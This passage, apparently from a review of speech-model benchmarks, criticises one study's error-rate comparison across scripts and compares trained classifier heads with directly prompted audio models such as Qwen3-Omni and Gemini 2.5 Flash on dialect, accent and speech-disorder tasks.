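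Chen and colleagues conclude that models do better on languages written in Latin script. Their evidence is weak because the main results report character error rates for these languages and word error rates, which are usually higher, for the others.

The same problem affects their test of instruction wording. They compared "Transcribe the audio into text" with an instruction that named the language, and report that naming it cut Qwen3-Omni's average error from 29% to 27%. Errors rose in ten of the 11 Latin-script languages and fell in ten of the 11 languages written in other scripts. We would expect this split if the two instructions had been scored with different metrics, and the labels in the two tables do contradict each other. Naming the language may help, but these figures cannot establish that it does.

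### Languages and models covered

| Benchmark | Languages | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic-SUPERB | English | The team's own models |
| Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2 | Mostly English, with speech recognition in at least nine others | Qwen2-Audio |
| ISA-Bench | English, with translation into Mandarin | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o Audio |
| PRiSM | English accents and well over 100 other languages | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Omni |
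| UltraEval-Audio | Ten, but the leaderboards use only English and Mandarin | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Omni |
| LoASR-Bench | 25 | Qwen3-Omni |

Tests of transcribing sounds or words cover the most languages, while tests of reasoning, emotion and following instructions remain mostly in English or Mandarin. The commercial models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released successors, so the scores do not describe the best systems available at the end of 2026.

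### Where trained heads are still needed

PRiSM also compared trained classifiers with models that answer questions directly. In the next table, the first column shows a frozen Whisper Small encoder with a trained head, and the second shows a text classifier trained on phones that Qwen3-Omni transcribed. The last two columns show models that answered directly, without examples. The row for dysarthria (speech impaired by weak muscle control) gives the rank correlation with experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. The dialect row gives the percentage of correct locations, and the other rows give F1.

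| Task | Whisper encoder, trained head | Qwen3-Omni's phones, trained classifier | Qwen3-Omni, asked | Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of dysarthria, Italian | 74.8 | 52.5 | 27.0 | 21.4 |
| Speech disorders in children | 99.5 | 98.9 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Language identification | 96.3 | 89.3 | 59.1 | 91.5 |
| Where a Hindi speaker comes from | 35.0 | 34.7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Accent group of an English speaker | 24.3 | 6.9 | 18.2 | 32.7 |

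When asked where a Hindi speaker came from, Qwen3-Omni answered New Delhi for nearly every recording. Yet a classifier trained on the model's phone transcripts identified the correct place 34.7% of the time, so the transcripts contained dialect information that the model did not use when asked. A wrong answer to an instruction does not show that the encoder missed the relevant sound, and a trained head can help check whether it did.

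The comparison favours the trained heads because they learn from labelled examples of each task. Gemini still recognized accents better than any of them, so asking a model directly is not always worse. The score from asking directly is also more relevant to someone without labelled data.

Trained heads remain necessary for testing self-supervised encoders such as WavLM, which cannot follow instructions. They are also the better test for tasks that need precise times or a comparison of voices. In Phase-2, most models gave no usable diarization for at least 97% of recordings, and their speaker verification was close to chance, while SUPERB's frozen encoders do both tasks well. Phase-2 also does not replace SUPERB's tests of separating voices and removing noise. It tests whether models can detect noise in a recording, but not whether they can remove it.
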